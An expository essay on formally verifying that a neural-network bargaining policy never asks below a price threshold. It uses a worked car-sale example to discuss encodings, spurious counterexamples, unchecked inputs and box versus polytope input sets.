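# Defining "all bargaining situations" as the input set for verifying a neural network

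## What it means to verify a bargaining policy over a set of inputs

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a stated set, whereas testing covers only the inputs that someone tried. Researchers have applied verification mostly to image classifiers and to controllers for aircraft and robots, but the same methods can apply to a network that bargains. A seller that uses a neural network to negotiate may want a proof that the network will never quote a price below some minimum, whatever the buyer does.

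The difficult part is defining "whatever the buyer does." A verifier works on a specified set of numerical inputs, so somebody has to decide which lists of numbers count as bargaining situations. No published work appears to define such a set for bargaining. Most of the evidence comes from work on images, control, text classification and tabular data, and worked examples are needed to show how much of it applies to bargaining.

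### Offers, reservation values and thresholds

The usual model of a negotiation is a game of alternating offers. In Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982), two players divide a pie of size 1. One proposes a split, and the other accepts or refuses it. After a refusal, the players swap roles and continue bargaining.

Designers of negotiating software often add a deadline. *A Negotiator's Backup Plan* (Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag, 2024) studies negotiations in which an agent that reaches the deadline without a deal receives its reservation value, which it knows and its opponent does not. In the paper's example, two friends have to agree on a restaurant, and one of them has time for a single proposal. Fast food is the best choice, because the other friend will very probably accept it. If the proposer has a meal in the freezer, worth 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the best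 proposal becomes sushi, which the proposer likes far more but the friend will probably refuse.

In a sale, each side's reservation value is a price. *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies* (2024) uses a business-school exercise about a used car, where the seller cannot go below $12,500 and the buyer cannot go above $13,500. Any price in between is better for both than no deal, and they bargain over how to split the $1,000 surplus.

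Here, a *policy* is a neural network that takes an encoded state of the negotiation (the time used and the bids so far) and returns an offer, an acceptance, or a refusal. The *threshold* is a stated minimum price, and a seller's policy must never offer or accept less.

A seller has an obvious private reason to want a proof about the threshold, which is to avoid selling at a loss. The reason to show the proof to the buyer is strategic. A buyer who knows that the seller would rather take $12,501 than lose the sale has cause to hold out for $12,501. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, recalls hitting on the answer as a graduate student: a bargainer's power over an opponent may come from an ability to tie its own hands. Delegating the sale to a policy that cannot go below $12,900 would tie the seller's hands, provided that the buyer believes it. The seller's word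 counts for little here, since every seller would say the same. A proof that the buyer or a third party can check counts for more. (The $12,900 is deliberate. A seller who publishes a threshold equal to its reservation price gives that price away.)

### The query

The statement to prove is short:

for every **x** in X, f(**x**) ≥ r

Here f is the policy, r is the threshold, and **x** is a whole input, which is a list of numbers. X is the *declared set*, the set of inputs over which someone asks the verifier to prove the property.

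Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, divides such statements into a precondition, which restricts the inputs, and a postcondition, which the outputs must satisfy. For the seller, the precondition is that **x** belongs to X and the postcondition is that the ask is at least r. *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (2024) makes the same division for trained control policies, with a precondition that covers only the part of the state space that is of interest. One of Albarghouthi's examples comes from a collision-avoidance network for aircraft: if the other aircraft is slow and at least 55,947 feet away, and one's own is fast, the network's score for doing nothing must stay below 1,500. An expert on collision avoidance has to write conditions like these and might still miss cases. Albarghouthi is among those who think specification is harder than verification.

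A *counterexample* is an input in the declared set on which the policy breaks the threshold. Verifiers usually try to find one. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes this as searching for an **x** in X that violates the property. If the verifier can show that no such **x** exists, it has proved the property.

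*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines a verifier as *sound* if it produces only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples, and *complete* if it produces one or the other for any network in finite time. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown". A counterexample is genuine in this sense if the input lies in X and the network's actual output on it is below r. Whether a buyer could ever cause the network to receive that input depends on how X is chosen, not on whether the verifier is sound.

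### A seller with three inputs

A small policy shows how all this works. It reads three numbers, each between 0 and 1, and returns an asking price:

f(t, x, y) = 0.8 − 0.3t − 0.3·max(0, x − y)

The first input, t, is the fraction of the time before the deadline that has passed. The other two, x and y, are bids the buyer has made, and it does not matter yet which ones. If 0 stands for $11,500 and 1 for $14,000, the threshold of 0.4 is the car seller's $12,500, and the opening ask of 0.8 is $13,500. The property covers only asks, so a rule for accepting bids would need its own property.

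The declared set is the whole box, which is every combination of t, x and y between 0 and 1. The ask falls as t rises and as x rises further above y, so its minimum is at t = 1, x = 1, y = 0, where it equals 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.2, or $12,000. The policy breaks the threshold there and everywhere else that t + max(0, x − y) exceeds 4/3, which is about 5 percent of the box.

This formula is too small to need a verifier, but it makes the two main kinds of verifier easy to follow. One kind, constraint solving, turns the network into a list of arithmetic statements. The term max(0, x − y) is a *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU, the most common building block of modern networks, and it splits into two cases. Either x ≤ y and the term is 0, or x > y and the term equals x − y. The solver adds the statement "the ask is below 0.4" and looks for numbers that satisfy all the statements at once. When x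 ≤ y, this would require t above 4/3, which the box forbids. When x > y, the solver finds t = 1, x = 1, y = 0 and returns that as a counterexample. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) proves that every ReLU network translates into this kind of arithmetic, in which an algorithm can in principle settle any statement. But each unit can double the number of cases, and the aircraft networks have 300 units. According to *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026), the early complete verifiers used general-purpose solvers that enumerate these cases, and the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids exponential time on the worst instances.

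Bound propagation passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. With x and y between 0 and 1, x − y lies between −1 and 1, the ReLU term between 0 and 1, and the ask between 0.2 and 0.8. These bounds are exact because each input appears in the formula only once. They loosen when an input appears twice. Bollig's notes include a network that uses a ReLU to compute the larger of two numbers as max(0, x − y) + y. Ranges alone put its output between 0 and 2, although the true output cannot exceed 1. A tighter method, CROWN, carries linear expressions in the original inputs through the layers, which preserves the fact that both terms contain the same y. The difference between the methods grows quickly with depth. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced CROWN's bounds with plain ranges for some of the inner units, the lower bound changed by 5.64 on one digit-recognising network and by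 792 on a deeper one.

Bound propagation by itself is incomplete because its bounds can be too loose to decide the problem. Branch and bound gives a complete verifier by splitting the problem wherever this happens and bounding each piece again. Splitting the example at x = y gives a piece with x ≤ y, where the ask is never below 0.5, and a piece with x > y, where it can fall to 0.2. A seller who wants to know the lowest ask, not just whether it clears 0.4, can use a variant like the one in *E-Globe* (2026), which tightens upper and lower bounds on the minimum until they differ by less than a chosen ε.

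Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the best tools have converged on bound propagation with branch and bound, run on graphics processors. The benchmark networks have from a few hundred to 138 million parameters. Size is less of an obstacle than it sounds for a bargaining policy with a handful of inputs, but the benchmarks for the largest networks usually specify a small input set, such as tiny changes to one photograph. One benchmark requires tools to check a property over an entire bounded state space, which is closer to what the seller wants. Its nine control tasks have two to six state variables.

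Verification tools also make mistakes. On the competition's main benchmarks, under the stricter scoring, the organisers counted two incorrect or unsupported results from the verifier CORA and five from NeuralSAT, compared with 2,437 instances that NeuralSAT settled. That is a low rate, but a buyer with money at stake may not want to trust a result they can't check. The organisers name machine-checkable proofs as a longer-term goal, but a seller would need them sooner to convince a sceptical buyer.

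### One network, two readings

So far the verdict on the small policy is that it fails. Whether it really does depends on what x and y are.

Suppose that x is the buyer's latest bid and y is the highest bid so far, including the latest. Then x can never exceed y, so max(0, x − y) is always 0 and the ask is 0.8 − 0.3t. The true minimum ask is 0.5, or $12,750, so the policy is safe by a margin of $250. The counterexample at t = 1, x = 1, y = 0 would require a latest bid of $14,000 and a highest bid of $11,500, which no negotiation can produce.

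Suppose that x is the previous bid and y the latest. Then x exceeds y whenever the buyer lowers their bid, and the policy responds by lowering its ask. For example, a buyer opens with 0.7 ($13,250) against the ask of 0.8, and the seller refuses. The buyer waits until the deadline, then bids 0.1 ($11,750). The policy computes 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.3·0.6 = 0.32 and asks for $12,300, which is $200 below the threshold. Any buyer can bid this way, and a buyer who has noticed the pattern will do so deliberately.

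The network, the box and the verifier's output are identical in the two cases. Only the *encoding* differs, which is the function that turns a negotiation into the numbers the network reads. Neither the formula nor the box contains this function. The mismatch between the sets of vectors a verifier handles and the situations they represent, which are what the seller cares about, is known as the embedding gap.

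### Sets that are too wide and sets that are too narrow

If y is the highest bid so far, the box is too wide. It contains inputs that cannot occur, and the verifier returns one of them, a *spurious counterexample*. The strongest threshold the seller can prove over the box is 0.2, even though the policy never asks for less than 0.5 in situations that can arise. The seller might throw out a sound policy, or retrain it to behave well in impossible situations. Other fields have the same problem. Albarghouthi points out that most combinations of pixels are meaningless noise, so requiring two image classifiers to agree on all of them is far stricter than necessary. A 2025 competition benchmark on electric power grids checks changes in load that, as its proposers acknowledge, do not exactly match physical laws.

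The obvious repair is to add the condition x ≤ y to the declared set. Verifiers accept only certain shapes of set, mainly boxes, but this condition is a simple one. If y is the highest bid so far, the condition removes only impossible inputs, and the verifier can now prove that the ask stays at or above 0.5. If y is the latest bid, the same condition excludes buyers who lower their bids. The verifier again returns a valid proof, but a buyer who drops from 0.7 to 0.1 still gets an ask of 0.32. That buyer's bids are an *unchecked situation*, a deliverable input outside the declared set, which the proof does not cover.

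People are more likely to catch a spurious counterexample than an unchecked situation. The counterexample is three concrete numbers, and someone who knows the encoding can see that they make no sense. When a situation goes unchecked, the verifier still reports success, so its output gives no sign of the error. Unchecked situations are also more dangerous in bargaining, because the other party chooses many of the inputs and has a reason to look for the ones the seller forgot.

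A single input set can both include impossible situations and omit possible ones. With y as the latest bid, the full box still contains t = 1, x = 1, y = 0, where the buyer once bid $14,000. This situation can't occur if the seller accepts any bid above its own ask, because it would have accepted that one immediately. The rules also allow a buyer to bid $11,000, which is encoded as −0.2, outside the box. If that bid comes at the deadline, after an opening bid of 0.7, the policy asks for 0.23.

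## What "all bargaining situations" could range over

A bid of $11,000 fell outside the seller's box because whoever drew the box had not considered that bid. To draw a better box, the seller needs a definition of a bargaining situation. Economic theory offers several, but none matches the input that negotiating software reads.

### Situations in bargaining theory

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) represents a two-person bargaining situation as a set of points in the plane. Each point stands for a deal the two people could make, and its coordinates are their utilities from that deal. Nash places the point for no cooperation, which later writers call the disagreement point, at (0, 0). He assumes that the set is compact (bounded, with its edges included) and convex (the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it). Convexity is a mild assumption, because two people who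 could agree on either of two deals could also agree to toss a coin between them.

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack own nine goods between them and have no money. Each of the 512 ways to divide the goods is a point. Nash's solution is the point where the product of their gains is largest. In that solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife, and Bill gains 12 while Jack gains 5.

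"All bargaining situations" would then mean all compact convex sets that contain the origin. The used-car sale is one of the simplest. A price of p is worth p − 12,500 to the seller and 13,500 − p to the buyer, so their gains always add up to $1,000. The gains also add up to $1,000 for a boat that its owner values at $50,000 and a buyer at $51,000. Nash's theory treats the two sales as the same situation, with the same solution, a gain of $500 each. It leaves out the bids, the deadline and the prices, so a price threshold of $12,900 can be expressed only as a gain of $400 for the seller. Nash also assumes that each bargainer fully knows the other's preferences, which no car seller does.

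Rubinstein's game of alternating offers brings the bids back into the model, so a situation is a history, the list of offers made and refused so far. Each offer is a number between 0 and 1, and a strategy must give a response to every list of such numbers, of every length. The equilibrium is "perfect", which means that each player's strategy must be a best response after every history, including histories that the two strategies would never produce together. Bargaining theory therefore already covers what a player would do in situations that nobody expects, but these situations are all legal, so none includes an offer outside the range from 0 to 1, such as 1.7 pies.

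*Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* points out that Nash's and Rubinstein's models also leave out any relationship between the parties beyond the bargain itself, and that payoffs in both depend only on the agreement reached. Neither model covers, for example, a buyer who hints at ordering ten more cars next year.

Later theory adds private information. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, build on it for TERMS-Bench, a test of negotiating agents based on large language models. In their general framework, each side has a hidden type, which consists of its reservation value, the payoff from its outside option, its urgency, and a behavioural trait such as an aggressive or conciliatory stance. A full description of a situation therefore includes facts that the policy never receives as input. But a buyer's type can affect the asking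 price only through what the buyer does, so a proof about the threshold that covers every possible sequence of bids also covers every type of buyer.

### What negotiating agents read

Chang (2020), in *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an early neural negotiator by trial and error against programmed opponents. One network decides whether to accept an offer, and another makes offers. Both take as input the opponent's current offer and the time step, which amount to two numbers when the parties are dividing one thing and four when they are dividing three. Chang fixed the deadline at 20 rounds, the reserve price at 0, and the weights each side puts on the three issues, and left all of these out of the input. The input also omits earlier offers, so the networks cannot distinguish an opponent who has raised an offer to 0.3 from one who has lowered it to 0.3.

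An agent in TERMS-Bench receives far more information. Each round it gets its role, its own reservation price, the permitted price range, the round number and round limit, the other side's current offer and message, and a log of the negotiation so far. It also learns which side opened. The two parties still negotiate only one price, and in the main test walking away is worth nothing to either. The simulated opponent also never takes back a concession, because the software forces each of its offers to be at least as generous as the last. The buyer who dropped from $13,250 to $11,750 could therefore never appear in TERMS-Bench, although an agent could take such a buyer's offers as input.

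Negotiations also differ in how many issues they cover. A sale might involve only a price, or a price, a delivery date and a warranty. Renting and Moerland (2024), in *Towards General Negotiation Strategies with End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, observe that earlier researchers either designed a policy for one fixed negotiation problem, so it could not be used on another, or described every problem with the same list of features, which loses information. They instead represent the negotiation as a graph, which can grow with the number of issues. This works better for bargaining but complicates verification, because the inputs no longer have one fixed length and anyone declaring an input set has to specify which graphs it covers.

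A proof about a network cannot cover information that the input encoding drops. Let e be the encoding, and suppose two situations p and q have the same code, e(p) = e(q). Then f(e(p)) = f(e(q)) for every network f, and any property of f at that input holds for both situations or for neither.

Often this is harmless, and even useful, since one check covers many situations. It causes trouble when the situations call for different thresholds. Suppose that another buyer has just offered the seller $13,000 by phone. The seller's reservation price is now $13,000, but the three-input policy has no input for phone calls. The only safe requirement is the highest threshold among all the situations that share a code:

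f(**x**) ≥ max { r(p) : e(p) = **x** }

If the phone could ring at any time, the policy must never ask for less than $13,000. Even the harmless version of the policy, which reads the highest bid so far, fails this requirement because its ask falls to $12,750 at the deadline. The better fix is to make the reservation price an input, as TERMS-Bench does, and require that the ask never fall below it.

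### From the network to the sale

A verifier's guarantee is about vectors, so it has to be connected to the sales a seller cares about. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) breaks that connection into steps. It starts from a problem space P, whose members are things people understand, such as negotiations with bids in dollars. The encoding e turns a member of P into a vector, the network f turns that into another vector, and a decoding u turns the result back into something meaningful. Ordinary code surrounds these steps, and for the car seller it keeps the clock, stores the bids and sends the messages.

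In the running example, e turns a bid of b dollars into (b − 11,500)/2,500, and u turns an output z into a price of 11,500 + 2,500z. Daggitt and colleagues' three lemmas, rewritten for the claim "never asks below $12,500", are as follows:

- **Program lemma.** For every pricing function h: if h returns at least $12,500 for every situation in P, then the seller's program never asks for less.
- **Encoding lemma.** For every network g: if g(**x**) ≥ 0.4 for every **x** in X, then u(g(e(p))) ≥ $12,500 for every situation p in P.
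- **Network lemma.** f(**x**) ≥ 0.4 for every **x** in X.

Together they give the result the seller wants. Only the network lemma involves the trained network, and it is the query a verifier answers.

The program lemma concerns conventional code. For example, it would fail if the program subtracted a loyalty discount from the network's price before sending it. Daggitt and colleagues expect little trouble with such lemmas, since researchers have decades of practice in proving properties of ordinary software.

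In the encoding lemma, the output side is easy here. A higher z always means a higher price, and 0.4 decodes to exactly $12,500. (It isn't always so easy. Chang's offer network outputs the parameters of a probability distribution, from which the program draws an offer. One of the distributions that worked well was the Cauchy, partly for its heavy tails. A Cauchy distribution gives some probability to every range of prices, however low, so no bound on the network's output is a bound on the offer unless the program cuts off the tail.)

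That leaves the input side, where the lemma is true if and only if X contains the code e(p) of every situation p in P. If even one code lies outside X, the lemma is false, because some network's demand is at least 0.4 everywhere in X but 0.3 at that code. If X also contains other points, the network lemma may fail because of a spurious counterexample.

A person can check the encoding lemma on paper when the encoding involves only three numbers and some arithmetic. In general, no practical method exists for this step, a problem Daggitt and colleagues call the embedding gap. Network verifiers cannot handle the arbitrary code inside e or the discrete items common in negotiations. Interactive theorem provers, in which a person writes a proof and a computer checks each step, can handle code, but the user would have to write out X by hand, in numbers without units, perhaps for tens of thousands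 of inputs.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the gap with a yes/no field coded as 0 or 1. For the car seller, this could be whether the buyer has seen the car. A verifier can restrict the field to its two legal values, but the proof then requires much more computation with each such field, and ten fields have 1,024 combinations. The usual practice is to let the field take any value from 0 to 1, so X also contains inputs with values such as 0.97, which match no possible buyer.

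Daggitt and colleagues' tool, also called Vehicle, closes part of the gap. The user writes the property in the problem's units and supplies the encoding, and a compiler translates both for the verifier. "The latest bid is between $11,000 and $14,000" would become −0.2 ≤ y ≤ 1. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the tool translates it back into dollars. Daggitt and colleagues demonstrated this on a controller that keeps a simulated car on the road. The conditions must be linear, so an encoding that divided the latest bid by the average bid would probably produce an error message instead of a proof.

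They add that Vehicle does not easily apply to language or images, where nobody has a clear criterion of correct behaviour. A negotiator that reads text is slightly different, because "Never ask for less than $12,500" is a clear criterion whatever the buyer writes, but the seller still lacks a description of P.

### Meaningful, typical and deliverable inputs

The lemmas say "every situation in P" and leave the choice of P to the user. The word "every" has at least three plausible readings:

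- A **meaningful** input encodes a negotiation that makes sense to people.
- A **typical** input is one that negotiations are reasonably likely to produce.
- A **deliverable** input is one that the world or the other party can actually cause the network to receive, sensible or not.

These three sets overlap, but no two are identical. The examples below assume the policy that reads the previous bid and the latest one, a program that forwards any number the buyer types and accepts any bid at or above its own ask, and buyers who mostly raise their bids.

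| Input | Meaningful | Typical | Deliverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer goes from $12,000 to $12,300 | yes | yes | yes |
| The buyer goes from $13,250 to $11,750 at the deadline | yes | no | yes |
| The buyer goes from $14,000 to $11,500 | yes | no | no, the program would have accepted $14,000 |
| The buyer goes from $13,250 to minus $100,000 | no | no | yes |
| A yes/no field has the value 0.97 | no | no | no |

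The argument for meaningful inputs is that people can read the resulting claim. Daggitt and colleagues want specifications written in terms of the problem so that experts in the subject, who may know nothing about machine learning, can check them. A sales manager can read a list of conditions on bids and dates and notice that it leaves out buyers who change their minds. If the verifier finds a counterexample, it describes a negotiation, and the manager can say what the price should have been.

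The argument for using typical inputs is that a network learns its behaviour from data, which cover only a small part of the space of possible vectors. Cordeiro and colleagues call this part the data manifold and describe it as the inputs the network will encounter in operation. They argue that off the manifold "there is no reason to require any particular behaviour from the network". This is sensible for an image classifier, since random noise has no correct label.

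The argument is much weaker for a price threshold. There may be no correct asking price for a buyer who bids minus $100,000, but any price below $12,500 is still incorrect. With a previous bid of $13,250 and half the time gone, the small policy responds to a bid of minus $100,000 by asking for minus $20,850, which means paying the buyer to take the car. A court might refuse to enforce such an obvious mistake. It would have less reason to intervene if a series of nonsensical inputs moved the ask to $12,300, which looks like an ordinary price.

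Limiting the set to "typical" situations also assumes that their frequencies won't change. Suppose one buyer in a thousand drops their bid at the deadline in a way that costs the seller $200. The average loss is 20 cents a sale, which a seller could reasonably ignore. If somebody posts the trick online, the average loss approaches $200 a sale as more buyers copy it. Such bids would still be rare in the seller's records from before the post.

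TERMS-Bench shows roughly how much we can learn from testing on typical inputs. It counts as failures any offers or acceptances worse than the agent's own reservation price, which is the seller's property with the threshold set at that price. Claude Opus 4.6 had no violations of this or any other critical rule in 1,800 negotiations, while Qwen3.6-Plus had at least one in about 2 percent of them. If the negotiations count as independent draws, a clean record supports a failure rate below about 1 in 600 against similar opponents, at 95 percent confidence. The restriction to similar opponents is a strong one, because a language model wrote the opponent's messages under instructions to be realistic and concise and to introduce no new numbers or factual claims. The test includes no gibberish and no opponents who invent a deadline to push the agent past its limit.

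The wording of a message, even a polite one, can change the price an agent settles for, which gives a buyer a reason to experiment. Zhang and colleagues compared opponents that followed the same bargaining rules and differed only in whether their tone gave accurate hints about their stance. Although the hints were useful information, all 13 language models captured less of the available surplus when they received them, by between 0.9 and 6.3 percentage points. This result doesn't show that a message can push an agent below its threshold.

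The argument for covering all deliverable inputs is that the seller wants the proof to show the buyer that holding out is pointless. A proof restricted to meaningful or typical inputs shows this only if the buyer behaves sensibly, which gives the buyer some reason to try something else. Because the buyer picks the inputs, the proof has to cover every message the buyer can send, including nonsensical ones that might lower the price.

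The objection is that this demands good behaviour on a huge number of nonsensical messages that no buyer will ever send. It has some force, because a network that holds its price on all of them may be harder to train or verify. But a price threshold is about the easiest requirement to meet on such messages, since the policy can repeat its last ask without understanding them.

The deliverable reading is also narrower than "all vectors". It excludes the yes/no field set to 0.97 and the buyer whose $14,000 offer the program would have accepted. Both exclusions depend on the seller's software, so changing the software can change the set.

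### Writing the set down

The deliverable reading is the easiest of the three to write down when the protocol is closed. Suppose that buyers can only type a number from $0 to $20,000 into a web form. Then x and y each lie between −4.6 and 3.4, t lies between 0 and 1, and the resulting box contains every deliverable input. It also contains some undeliverable ones, such as a refused bid of $20,000. The policy's lowest ask over the whole box is $6,750, but a real buyer could only get it down to just over $8,700, by bidding slightly under $13,500 at the start and $0 at the deadline. Both asks are low enough to make the policy unsafe, so checking the box gives the correct verdict even though its minimum is wrong.

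Fewer negotiations between software agents now follow a strict format. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, study A2A, a protocol for messages between AI agents that more than 150 organisations have adopted. A2A specifies how messages are sent but not what they contain, so Albayaydh and Zhao add a format for alternating offers. Each message must be an offer, an acceptance or an exit, turn numbers must go up by one, the two sides' shares of an issue may not add up to more than 1, and neither side may change the deadline. A program between the agents sends back any message that breaks these rules. If the program works, the rules also describe every message that can be delivered, and most of the rules are simple conditions on numbers.

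Albayaydh and Zhao's unstructured condition had no such rules. Two language models negotiated in free text over how to divide two goods, and a program searched for the word ACCEPT to decide whether they had agreed. It counted 27 agreements in 30 trials. Albayaydh and Zhao then read the other three transcripts and found that two were real agreements. In one, an agent had described the agreed split without writing ACCEPT, and in the other the word was on the wrong line. In the third transcript, an agent had accepted its own counter-proposal. If a parser can't reliably find agreements in conversations between two cooperative programs, a definition of "meaningful negotiation" in terms of words and formats will miss real negotiations too.

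For free text, the deliverable set is again the simplest to state. It contains every sequence of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) up to the length limit. This definition is exact, but no verifier can check every message individually. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000, there are 10^5000 messages of the maximum length alone. The other readings are harder to define, because nobody has an exact definition of a message that makes sense, and "typical" needs a model of the distribution. The typical set then consists of the messages to which that model assigns high probability.

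If the protocol is fully open, no choice of X can rule out losses from terms other than the price. Suppose a buyer writes, "I'll pay $12,600 if you include winter tyres", and the tyres cost the seller $300. The price is above the threshold, but the seller is left with $12,300. Buyers can also ask for instalments, a longer warranty or a discount on the next car. The input may well be in the declared set and the proof may be valid, but the proof covers only the price, and the loss comes from the other terms. To prevent this, the seller has to restrict what an agreement can contain, or define the threshold in terms of utility and find a way to value every term a buyer might propose.

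## Boxes and polytopes as input sets

A seller whose buyers can only type numbers into a web form knows which inputs can arrive, but still has to describe them as a set that a verifier accepts, usually a box or a polytope. A *box* gives each input its own interval. A *polytope* adds linear inequalities that link the inputs, such as x ≤ y.

### Writing the set for a verifier

Many verifiers read their queries in a shared language, VNN-LIB. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, give the latest version of this language a formal grammar and an exact meaning. A query first declares a network and names its inputs and outputs, then lists assertions about them. If the seller names the inputs t, x and y and the output ask, the assertions are:

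```
(assert (and (>= t 0.0) (<= t 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= x 0.0) (<= x 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= y 0.0) (<= y 1.0)))
(assert (<= x y))
(assert (< ask 0.4))
```

The first three lines define the box, and the fourth cuts it down to a polytope. The last line describes a violation, so the property holds if no input satisfies all five assertions.

The language also has an "or", so a set can consist of several polytopes. The seller might need this if the program sends −1 for both x and y until the buyer has made a bid. The declared set is then the polytope above plus the case x = y = −1, without the points between them.

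The seller also has to choose a number type. Networks run on rounded, floating-point numbers, but many verifiers calculate as if the numbers were exact. Roy and colleagues allow this only if the query uses the type "real". By choosing that type, the seller acknowledges that rounding could make the result wrong. With a margin of $250 above the threshold, the seller can probably accept that risk.

Although the language allows polytopes, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Fit-LRP*, observe that leading verifiers typically assume a box. The reason lies in the last step of bound propagation. For x − y between −1 and 1, the term max(0, x − y) never rises above the straight line (x − y + 1)/2. Substituting this line into the policy gives

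ask ≥ 0.65 − 0.3t − 0.15(x − y)

To minimise the right-hand side over a box, the verifier sets each input separately to whichever end of its interval gives the lower value. Here those values are t = 1, x = 1 and y = 0, which give a bound of 0.2. Over a polytope the inputs constrain each other, so the verifier has to solve a linear program. Boxes are also easy to split, since cutting one in two gives two smaller boxes, and a graphics processor can handle large batches of boxes in parallel.

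Most benchmarks in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, bound each input separately. All 24 benchmarks in the main track came in both the old and the new version of VNN-LIB, and tools used the old version when they could not parse something in the new one. Four benchmarks in a second track came only in the new version, and six of the thirteen tools appear in that track's results.

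### How little of a box may be possible

Suppose a policy reads the buyer's last five bids, and no bid may be lower than the one before it. The box contains every list of five numbers between 0 and 1. Any five different numbers can appear in 5! = 120 orders, and only one of these is rising, so the possible lists fill 1/120 of the box. For k bids the share is 1/k!, which is 1/2 for two bids and less than 1 in 3.6 million for ten.

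Weights fit a box even less well. A policy that handles several issues might take three weights that add up to 1, representing how much the seller cares about price, delivery and warranty. In the cube of all possible triples, these form a flat triangle with no volume. The seller can recover some volume by dropping the third weight and letting the program calculate it as 1 − w₁ − w₂. The other two must then satisfy w₁ + w₂ ≤ 1, so the valid inputs fill half of a square. For k weights, they fill 1/(k − 1)! of the (k − 1)-dimensional box.

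Requiring w₁ + w₂ + w₃ to equal exactly 1 also risks excluding inputs that the seller's program sends. One such input is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, because computers store decimals in rounded form and the stored values do not add up to exactly 1. It is safer to allow any sum between, say, 0.999999 and 1.000001.

A box also lets a yes/no input take values in between, so the input for whether a sale includes winter tyres could be 0.5. A box admits even more invalid inputs when the choice is among several options. Three yes/no inputs d₁, d₂ and d₃ for collection, road delivery and rail delivery have eight combinations, and only three of them choose exactly one option. The equality d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = 1 removes the other five, but it still admits fractional values such as d₁ = d₂ = d₃ = 1/3.

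These volumes measure how much of the input set could contain spurious counterexamples, not whether it contains any. A verifier searches for the worst input in the set, so a box that is 99 percent impossible produces no spurious counterexamples if the policy holds its price everywhere in it. For example, a policy whose asking price was 0.8 − 0.3t regardless of the bids would pass verification on the whole box. But a sound policy fails if it violates the property in even a tiny impossible corner.

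### What the verifier does with x ≤ y

In the harmless reading of the running example, y is the highest bid so far, so the seller may add the constraint x ≤ y. Whether this helps depends on the verification method.

Plain interval propagation does not use the constraint x ≤ y. It starts from one interval per input, and the constraint changes none of the three intervals, because x and y can each still take any value from 0 to 1. The method again bounds x − y between −1 and 1 and gives a lowest ask of 0.2.

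A constraint solver uses the inequality directly. The case x > y now contradicts an assertion, so the solver discards it and is left with x ≤ y, where the ask is never below 0.5.

Between these extremes are methods that use part of the information. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) describes a technique called relaxed clipping, which shrinks the input region to the tightest box around whatever the constraints leave. Here the constraints leave a triangle, and the tightest box around it is the original square, so at first nothing changes. Splitting helps. If x lies between 0.5 and 1, then y ≥ x puts y between 0.5 and 1 too, so x − y is at most 0.5 and the ask is at least 0.35. The other half, with x below 0.5, gives the same bound. Cutting the range of x into n equal slices gives a bound of

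0.5 − 0.3/n

Three slices are enough to prove the seller's threshold of 0.4, but no number of slices can prove 0.5, the true minimum. Yarbrough and colleagues warn of this problem: when a verifier approximates a slanted boundary with upright boxes, the number of pieces can grow very rapidly, and the procedure may never finish.

Fit-LRP leaves the inner steps unchanged and solves a linear program over the exact polytope at the end. For the small policy, it minimises 0.65 − 0.3t − 0.15(x − y) subject to x ≤ y. This gives 0.35 without any splitting, which is better than 0.2 but still below 0.5, because the straight line that replaced the ReLU had to hold over the whole box. A tool that applied the constraint one step earlier would establish that x − y can't exceed 0, so the ReLU would always be off and the bound would be 0.5 immediately. Clip-and-Verify has a second technique, complete clipping,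 that can use a single linear constraint exactly in this way. It applies multiple constraints one after another, which is faster than handling them together but gives looser bounds.

The gains on real problems can be large. In one of Yarbrough and colleagues' tests, a spacecraft approaches a dock, with octagonal limits on its position and velocity, and the verifier has to show that a quantity stays negative. Using the box gave an upper bound of +23.1, reached at a corner outside the permitted region. Using the exact region gave −0.82, which proved that the quantity stays negative. Across their benchmarks, the method cut the branching on the hardest region by a factor of 47. These are control problems with few inputs, so they are closer to the car sale than image classifiers are.

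### Building the polytope from a box

There is another way to get rid of the impossible half of the square, which works even with a tool that accepts only boxes. The seller replaces y with a new input s, also between 0 and 1, and calculates y from it:

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − x − s)

The value y is x plus s, capped at 1. It is never below x, because s is never negative. Every permitted pair (x, y) can arise, because setting s = y − x produces it. The box of all (t, x, s) therefore yields exactly the triples (t, x, y) with x ≤ y.

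A function like this is a *generator*. It uses one ReLU, so the seller can attach it to the front of the policy as an extra layer and verify the combined network over a plain box. The same step works for longer histories, where each bid after the first is the previous bid plus a new non-negative input, capped at 1. For k bids, this takes k − 1 ReLUs and maps the full cube onto the region of rising bids, which has 1/k! of the cube's volume.

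The generator makes the input set exact, but the verifier's bound can still be loose. Plain intervals lose the connection between x and y. They put y between 0 and 1 and x − y between −1 and 1, so the lower bound on the ask is 0.2 again. A verifier that splits the new ReLU into its two cases recovers the connection. If the cap is inactive, x − y = −s, and if it is active, x − y = x − 1. Neither value can be positive, so the ask is at least 0.5.

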